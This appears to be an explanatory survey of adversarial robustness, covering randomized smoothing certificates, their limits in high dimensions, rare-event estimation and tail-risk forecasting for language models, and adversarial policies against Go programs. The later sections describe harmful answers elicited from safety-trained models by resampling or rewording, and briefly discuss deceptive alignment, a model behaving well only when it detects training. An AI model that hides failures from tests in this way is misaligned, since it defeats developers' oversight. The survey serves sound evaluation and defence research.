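Researchers rank defences by robust accuracy, the share of all test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, a data-extraction exercise, contains what appears to be a copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking from about 2024. The top entry had a robust accuracy of 71.07% and a clean accuracy of 93.27%, and its training used an additional 50 million synthetic images. Later entries may have surpassed it.

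That network was far more robust than the ResNet-18 networks in *PRBench*, and it lost less clean accuracy. Robustness learned on training images often fails to carry over to new ones, and the extra images may have reduced this problem. Even so, the network mislabelled about 29% of the test images, either with or without an attack. The true share with an error inside the attack budget could be higher, because AutoAttack can miss errors too.

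## Worst-case guarantees computed from random noise

When an attack fails, the network may still have errors that the attack missed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change up to a stated length alters a classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing uses random noise to compute certificates for networks of any design. The certificates apply to a new classifier that returns the network's most common answer on noisy copies of the input, so the network itself may remain fragile.

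### From privacy to robustness

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) borrows its method from differential privacy, which adds randomness to a calculation on a database so that altering one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible results. The paper treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

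Their network adds random noise to the picture or to the output of one of its layers, and they average its score for each label over many draws. They add enough noise that no permitted change to the picture can raise or lower an average score by more than a fixed factor F, apart from a small extra amount b. If the top label's average score is s₁ and the runner-up's is s₂, then after any permitted change the first is still at least (s₁ − b)/F and the second is at most Fs₂ + b. The answer therefore can't change if

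s₁ > F²s₂ + (1 + F)b.

This was the first certified defence to work on networks as large as those used for ImageNet, but the guarantee was loose because the true safe distance was always longer than the certified one.

### A vote among noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. Their smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of the image. They estimate the probability p that a noisy copy gets this label by sampling, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network.

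1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the picture, run each through the network and note the most common label.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), using the limit in place of p. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. A unanimous vote has probability p^100,000, which is below 0.1% unless p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. Therefore, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 for noise with σ = 0.5. If 1,000 of the copies had received other labels, the lower limit on p would be 0.989 and the radius 2.3σ.

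A unanimous vote is the best possible result, so the number of draws sets a ceiling on the radius.

| Draws, all agreeing | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.3σ |

At the bottom of the table, ten times as many draws add only about half a σ to the radius.

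The procedure assumes the worst about the remaining votes, namely that they all go to a single rival label. If p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up, the radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With p = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ if one rival received all the other votes. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, this kind of worst-case analysis has performed better than guarantees derived from differential privacy or information theory.

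### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose an attacker moves the picture from x to x + δ, so the vote is now among noisy copies of x + δ. We know only that a share 1 − p of the noisy copies of x get other labels, and we need to find the largest share of the noisy copies of x + δ that could get them.

Imagine someone designing the network to make that share as large as possible. Giving a point another label uses up part of the budget of 1 − p, in proportion to the density of the original cloud at that point. It gains votes in proportion to the density of the shifted cloud there. The gain per unit of budget is the ratio of the two densities,

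exp((u‖δ‖ − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

where u is the point's distance from x in the direction of δ. The ratio depends only on u and grows with it. The designer should therefore start with the points furthest along δ and work back until the budget runs out, which produces a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Cohen and colleagues point out the similarity to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

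This boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ from the new centre. The original label therefore keeps at least a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the vote, which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

If the winning label is correct, the noise error rate μ is 1 − p, so σΦ⁻¹(p) equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the half-space formula. This formula gives the original network's distance to the nearest error only if the boundary is flat, but it gives a safe distance for the voting classifier whatever the boundary's shape. This is because, for a given μ, a perturbation can add the most wrong votes when the errors fill a half-space.

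The vote share alone can't justify a larger radius, since the network might have a flat boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, voting never changes the answer, and if p is known exactly, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary.

### The guarantee covers only the vote

If the network's only errors fill a tiny ball next to the picture, a tiny change to the picture can fool the network but not the majority vote over noisy copies, because almost none of the copies land in the ball before or after the change. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out small adversarial perturbations. The guarantee covers only the vote, so it doesn't apply if a developer certifies the vote but then answers with a single run of the network.

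Voting can also make a classifier less robust. For the earlier network, whose errors are all the points more than 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 picture, voting with σ = 0.1 gives a certified radius of about 0.23. The voting classifier changes its answer once the picture moves about 1.4, because more than half of the noisy copies are then errors. The certificate is correct for the voting classifier, but the original network withstands changes of up to 5.71, about four times as large as the voting classifier can.

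A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. The 99.9% confidence applies to each certificate separately, so up to about one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong.

In practice, the classifier has to estimate the winning label from a limited number of noisy copies, and it abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can't make another label win, but may be able to bring the vote close to a tie and force frequent abstentions.

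### Why the certificate doesn't need to find the nearest error

Sutton and colleagues argue that certifying robustness with random noise may require a number of draws that grows exponentially with the input dimension n, while another procedure uses 100,000 draws for pictures of any size. The numbers of draws differ because the noise vectors have different lengths in the two cases.

Suppose an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary. If the noise is ten times as long as d, its standard deviation σ in each value is only 0.026d, and practically no noisy copy crosses the boundary. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 3.8σ, or about a tenth of d, which is valid but far below the true distance. The number of draws needed grows exponentially, and certifying nearly all of d with the same noise would take more than 10³⁰⁰ draws.

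Smoothing avoids that problem by using much longer noise. With σ = 0.43d, the noise is typically 167 times as long as d, and about 1% of the copies cross the boundary. The same 100,000 draws then certify a radius of about 0.98d. The number of draws needed depends on p and the required confidence, while n affects only the noise's length.

Random noise is still a poor way to find the original network's nearest errors, but the certificate requires only an accurate estimate of the vote. In high dimensions, however, the network has to recognise pictures after the addition of a very long noise vector.

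### Results and costs on ImageNet in 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and certified a sample of 500 test images. They added noise in training because an ordinary network may not recognise noisy pictures, which look very different from clean ones. The table shows their highest certified accuracy at each radius, with the corresponding noise scale and clean accuracy.

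| Certified ℓ2 radius | Noise scale σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The third row seems to contain a mistake. 100,000 draws of noise with σ = 0.50 can't certify a radius above 1.9, so the 19% probably goes with σ = 1.00 and an accuracy of 44%.

A perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The noise is much longer than these radii: at σ = 0.25, its length is typically 97, almost 200 times the radius of 0.5 in the first row.

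The developer has to choose between accuracy and large certificates. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 makes the certified radius four times as large for the same vote, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked images from 67% to 44%. Heavier noise also reduces how many images the classifier can certify at small radii.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At that speed, one card would need about 64 days to certify the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Classifying an image without certifying it was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. When the classifier had to be 99.9% confident of the winning class, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

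### Certified results in 2026

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise would pass through the network, which it treats as linear near the picture. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method reportedly achieves higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and computes certificates nearly ten times as fast. Cohen and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, doesn't require the network to be even approximately linear.

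The same paper's comparison with earlier methods shows how much smoothing depends on training with noise. One method from 2020 uses uniform noise to certify predictions against changes whose absolute values add up to no more than a set total. For a total of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 69.8% with a network trained on noise but 10.2% with one trained without it, about the same as guessing among the ten classes.

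Other researchers build the guarantee into the network instead of using noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The scores can't change faster than the picture does, so the gap between the top two scores gives a radius within which the label can't change. This certificate applies to the network itself, holds with certainty and needs only one run.

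Smoothing also produces a slowly changing function. If p(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets a particular label, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit that x moves. This holds for any network, whereas Hu and colleagues have to restrict the network's design.

Their largest network has two billion parameters. On ImageNet, it had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this type, and an accuracy of 41.0% without an attack. A version trained for a radius of 0.14 reached 41.2% certified accuracy and 57.0% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with extra synthetic images had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at radius 0.42 and an accuracy of 92.7% without an attack.

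Hu and colleagues report these as the best results among methods of this type. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 had already reached 37% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 in 2019. That figure comes from only 500 images, and the certificates hold with high probability, but the extra computation in smoothing still gave substantially higher accuracy at this radius.

### The limit on changes to every value

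The certified radius is an ℓ2 distance, so it offers little protection against attacks that change every value slightly. If an attack can change all n values of an input, an ℓ2 radius R guarantees safety only when each value changes by less than R/√n. For an ImageNet picture, the radius of 1.9 from the worked example guarantees safety only up to about 1.25/255 per value. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has fewer values, the same radius guarantees safety up to 8.8/255 per value.

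Certifying the common budget of 8/255 on ImageNet would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise can't do much better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show this with a network that adds up all n values and changes its answer when the total is too high. If the noise in each value is independent and has standard deviation σ, the noise in the total has standard deviation σ√n. For large n it is nearly normal, whatever the distribution of the noise in each value. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by nε, which is enough to change the vote once ε reaches about

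σΦ⁻¹(p)/√n.

This is exactly what the Gaussian certificate guarantees per value. A certificate based only on the vote share must also hold for this network, so it can't guarantee more.

The limit they prove for networks of any input size is slightly looser. For two classes and p = 0.99, it is 7.1σ/√n, about three times the Gaussian certificate of 2.3σ/√n. Uniform noise gives much weaker guarantees. If it changes each value by up to b, the certified change per value is less than 2b/n, even if the vote is unanimous. On CIFAR-10, noise as large as the whole brightness range would certify a change of less than 0.17/255 per value.

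*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to noise that may be correlated between pixels. A guarantee that holds for every possible network requires the noisy copies of the original picture to overlap heavily with those of the changed one. Otherwise, some network could tell the two sets apart and label them differently. A change of ε to each of a picture's n values has length ε√n, so the noise must be spread over a similar distance in that direction. A full set of perpendicular directions can be chosen so that at least half of them require about this much spread. The variance of the noise in almost every pixel therefore has to grow in proportion to ε²n, and in large enough pictures the noise overwhelms the content.

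They conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the radius by √n is almost optimal. On CIFAR-10, where n is fairly small, they combined this method with a form of adversarial training and certified 62.6% of test images against changes of up to 2/255 per value, the best result in their comparison. Accuracy without an attack was 78.8%.

Larger pictures may allow heavier noise, which could offset the loss. If a picture is enlarged only by copying its pixels, σ can grow in proportion to √n without reducing accuracy, and the guarantee per value stays the same.

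Kumar and colleagues tested how much this helps. On CIFAR-10 pictures at 8, 16 and 32 pixels per side, light noise of a fixed scale gave larger certificates at higher resolutions, even for some norms where the theory predicts smaller ones. But at σ = 0.25, the typical ℓ2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the guarantee per value fell by nearly the factor of seven that the √n rule predicts. Their explanation is that people generally use high-resolution photographs for tasks that need the extra detail.

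These limits apply to certificates that use only the vote shares. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more information about the network could justify larger certificates, and they recommend developing noise that adapts to the input. Blum and colleagues suggest compressing the image to fewer dimensions before adding noise, but leave this to future work.

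## Predicting searched-for failures from sampled behaviour

A smoothing certificate covers only a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, but most systems answer with a single run. Their developers often have little evidence beyond random tests. Even if those tests find no failures, they support only limited conclusions about the failures a search could find.

### A record with no errors

If a network's noise error rate is μ, the chance that it labels all N independent noisy copies correctly is (1 − μ)^N. This is below 5% whenever μ is more than about 3/N, since −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After N draws without an error, we can therefore be 95% confident that μ is below 3/N.

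If the decision boundary is flat, the half-space formula turns this limit into a minimum distance to the nearest error. These are the distances for σ = 0.1.

| Draws, all correct | Upper limit on μ | Minimum distance if the boundary is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 in a billion | 0.58 |

Taking a million times as many random draws only about doubles the predicted distance to the nearest error, and none of these predictions holds if the errors form a small region close to the picture. In Rossolini's tests of a ResNet-50 network, many pictures showed no errors in 700,000 draws, which puts the error rate μ below about 4 in a million. An attack of the same ℓ∞ size still found an error for these pictures.

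Sampling with heavier noise could rule out errors at larger distances. If the boundary is flat, a million correct draws at σ = 0.6 would imply that the nearest error is at least 2.7 away. But networks make many errors at that noise level. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noise with σ = 0.6, and it still mislabelled about 40% of noisy test images.

Ford and colleagues' error-rate limit of 10⁻¹⁵ for a distance of 5 at this noise scale also applies to a clean image if the boundary is flat. Changes shorter than 5 are almost imperceptible in an ImageNet photograph, even when they are chosen to maximise the difference on a standard measure of similarity. Confirming a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ by direct sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ draws without an error. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet in 2019, that would take one graphics card about 100,000 years per photograph.

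### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

Multi-level splitting can estimate much smaller probabilities than direct sampling can. Webb and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Zhao describes their method as the first estimator of this kind to treat the network as a black box. The method ranks noisy copies of an image by a margin s, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. A copy counts as an error when s is zero or higher.

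1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies and calculate the margin of each.
2. Set a threshold that only the top tenth exceed. Discard the other copies and replace them with duplicates of the survivors.
3. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to the region above the threshold.
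4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived at each level:

μ = P[s ≥ L₁] × P[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × P[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ],

where the Ls are the thresholds. If a tenth of the copies survive at each of nine levels, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. The procedure needs 1,000 copies per level and the random steps between levels, whereas direct sampling would need billions of draws.

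Webb and colleagues reported that their method could reproduce formal verification results on benchmark problems and also handle larger networks. In 2021, Tit and colleagues proposed a more efficient version called "last particle", which discards only the copy with the lowest margin at each step.

Splitting can fail if the copies gather in a region where the margin rises at first but never reaches zero. It may then miss a separate region of errors and give an estimate that is too low.

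Even a correct estimate of a tiny error probability does not rule out a nearby error. If the decision boundary is flat, resisting the usual CIFAR-10 attacks requires an error rate of 10⁻²³, which splitting could in principle measure with 23 levels. But a small ball of errors touching the image could have a far lower probability than that.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word, so the half-space formula has no direct counterpart for text. Researchers instead choose a distribution of whole inputs and estimate how often the model fails on inputs drawn from it.

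In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small transformers would output a particular token next when given random inputs from distributions such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The models had one, two or four layers and always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

For each of eight input distributions, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to estimate the true probabilities. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually miss the target token. The estimates of the true probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

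One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the target token more likely. To correct for this, it weights each success by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution:

μ = the average over q of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if input x produces the target token, otherwise 0].

An input that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p therefore counts as a thousandth of a success. Wu and Hilton tried one version that adjusts each token position separately and another that takes a guided random walk through complete inputs.

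Their other approach does not search for inputs that trigger the target token. In its main version, they recorded the model's internal values, or activations, just before the output for n ordinary inputs. They split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which gave n² artificial samples. The estimate is the share of these samples that would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

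Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Adjusting each token position separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton caution that they studied only inputs with independently drawn tokens and outputs of a single token. The failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

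They also give an example in which estimating a probability is easy but finding an input is not. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random, so the probability of any particular string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. In image classifiers, a gradient attack can find errors in only a few steps even when they are extremely rare under noise, so the probability of a failure does not determine how hard it is to find.

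Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multi-level splitting to the same models and input distributions. They moved the copies through activation space instead of changing the text. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no triggering input. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

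Splitting generally did better when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, and recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more. Splitting relies on a fitted distribution of ordinary activations. For inputs made of hexadecimal characters, this distribution had the wrong tails, and splitting badly underestimated some probabilities.

Wu and Hilton dealt with zero estimates by using the known true probabilities to rescale each method's results. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment. An estimate of zero is particularly risky in a safety test because it can mean that the method missed a failure that exists.

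### Repeating the same request

Deployed language models often choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without adding anything designed to bypass their safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

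| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | At least one in 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes could have a large effect. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers. The figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false alarm rate on that model's answers was at most about 2 in 100,000, if false alarms were spread evenly over the requests. The rate could be higher for other models.

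To reduce the number of answers needed, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a modified version of each model that gives harmful answers more often. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from direct sampling. For example, it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

This works only if the modified model produces all the important kinds of failure often enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls failing to do this under-coverage, and warns that it can make estimates highly variable or cause them to collapse.

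Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The modified model fails in the first way 10% of the time but in the second way no more often than the original. A sample of 1,000 answers will usually contain about 100 failures of the first kind and none of the second, so the estimate will be one in a million, half the true total. About one in 1,000 such samples will include a failure of the second kind, which raises the estimate to around one in 1,000. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all are too low, and nothing in a typical sample reveals the problem.

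The probability also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, even without trying to defeat the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They therefore consider an estimate for a single request a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. Someone who tries many wordings is much more likely to get a harmful answer than someone who repeats a typical one.

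### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the most dangerous request in a large set from a much smaller set. For each request x, they defined the elicitation probability p(x) as the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability gives useful information even when no sampled answer has been harmful.

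They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that the highest scores grow in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts this pattern for many distributions. To make a forecast, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend it.

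Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will halve again each time the group becomes ten times smaller, giving thresholds of 10⁻² for the top 0.01% and 10⁻¹ for the top 0.001%. A test of 1,000 requests could therefore be used to predict that some requests produce the behaviour at least one time in ten, even though no request in the test came close to that rate.

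Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their corresponding base models. They had another language model generate 100,000 requests per substance, then used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the probability of a particular harmful answer or keyword. This is only a proxy for the probability of any useful answer, but it takes less computation to calculate.

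Across all these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts of the risk at 90,000 requests from 900, the figure was 86%. The average error across the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes wrong by a factor of thousands.

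Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fitting only ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to which requests are in the test set, and that a small set may not capture the extreme tail.

The forecasts also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution and that people do not adapt their requests to the model's answers. The worst of 90,000 random requests may be much less dangerous than one found by a search that learns from each failed attempt. Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new requests, but these predictions also apply to a set of requests, not to an adaptive attacker.

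### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, has excellent average performance but loses to a strategy found by search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat it. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the opponent learned from repeated games against it. The opponent won more than 97% of games when KataGo was running at superhuman settings.

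The opponent played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe. The same strategy worked against other strong programs, and a human expert learned to use it without help from a computer.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on positions from known attacks, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the earlier attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained to beat the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original ring strategy.

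1,000 straight wins would show with 95% confidence that a program loses less than 0.3% of games against opponents of the same kind. This limit does not apply to an opponent selected because it beats the program. Go has no equivalent of perturbation length, so these results don't test the half-space model. But they show that the difference between average and worst-case performance isn't specific to image classifiers or to imperceptible changes.

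### The case for worst-case guarantees

Some AI safety researchers, including Garrabrant in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), argue that rare failures matter because optimization can find them. An exception that would almost never occur by chance can become the usual result of a process that selects for it. Garrabrant therefore recommends treating exceptions as carefully as a mathematician would when reasoning about systems under strong optimization.

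*Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* (Christiano, 2018) argues that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough if a powerful system could quickly cause irreversible damage. The system's developers also need assurance that it won't fail catastrophically on unusual inputs.

Wu and Hilton add that a system may encounter far more inputs in deployment than in training, and that their distribution may change even without an attacker. They are particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only when it detects signs of being in training. Random tests that resemble training would then predict its behaviour in deployment poorly.

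Wu and Hilton think estimating the probability of such failures could also help prevent them. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, since it uses inputs that trigger the failure. Methods that work from activations could in principle reduce the probability of failures that nobody has managed to trigger, but so far they have been less accurate on Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

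Zhao replies that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary, especially for large models in benign environments. On this view, worst-case robustness mainly concerns security, whereas safety engineers need to know whether the probability of failure is acceptably low. They might, for example, require an emergency shutdown system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 independent tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the system met this limit, provided the tests matched the conditions of use. Redundancy and human oversight can also stop a model's error from causing an accident.

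This reply is convincing when nothing in the environment selects for the model's failures and an individual failure is tolerable. It is weaker for systems used at very large scale. A million tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million, which would mean as many as 3,000 failures a day for a system that answers a billion requests a day. Search can also occur without a malicious attacker. People may reword a request until they get the answer they want, and an automated system may try many plans and keep the one that a flawed model scores highest.

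### When extrapolation is justified

A simple bound shows how far a sampled failure rate can carry over to other inputs. Let p be the distribution of test inputs, and μ the failure rate on it. If no input is more than R times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most

R × μ.

If no input is more than R times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of R. After a million tests without a failure, a shift with R = 100 therefore allows a deployment failure rate of at most about 0.03%. This bound requires knowing R, but it requires no assumptions about the model's internals or the shape of its error set.

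The same reasoning covers a weak form of search, in which an attacker draws k inputs from the test distribution and uses the worst one. The attack succeeds only if at least one draw is a failure, so its chance of success is at most k × μ. After a million clean tests, an attacker who draws 1,000 inputs has at most a 0.3% chance of finding a failure. Jones and colleagues' forecasts suit this kind of search and may remain useful when k is too large for the bound to help.

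A search guided by gradients or by the model's earlier answers can go straight to an input that random sampling would almost never produce. If the tests use strings of 20 tokens, drawn uniformly from the 48,262 tokens in Wu and Hilton's models, each string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. R is then about 10⁹⁴ for an attacker who always uses one particular string, and no feasible number of clean tests gives a useful limit on that attacker's success.

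Wu and Hilton's proposal for detecting deceptive alignment has the same problem. They suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. This makes R finite, but it may also make the relevant failures so rare that detecting them would require a very accurate estimate of a tiny probability.

For image classifiers, the half-space model avoids the problem of R's enormous value by making an assumption about geometry instead of requiring knowledge of the attacker. The extrapolation is reasonable if the error rate rises with the noise scale as a flat boundary predicts, and if strong attacks on a sample of pictures find errors at about the predicted distances. Even then, it is an estimate for similar pictures and networks, not a guarantee for any one of them. Language models have no established geometric rule of this kind, so a developer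 who expects an adaptive search needs to run one in testing.
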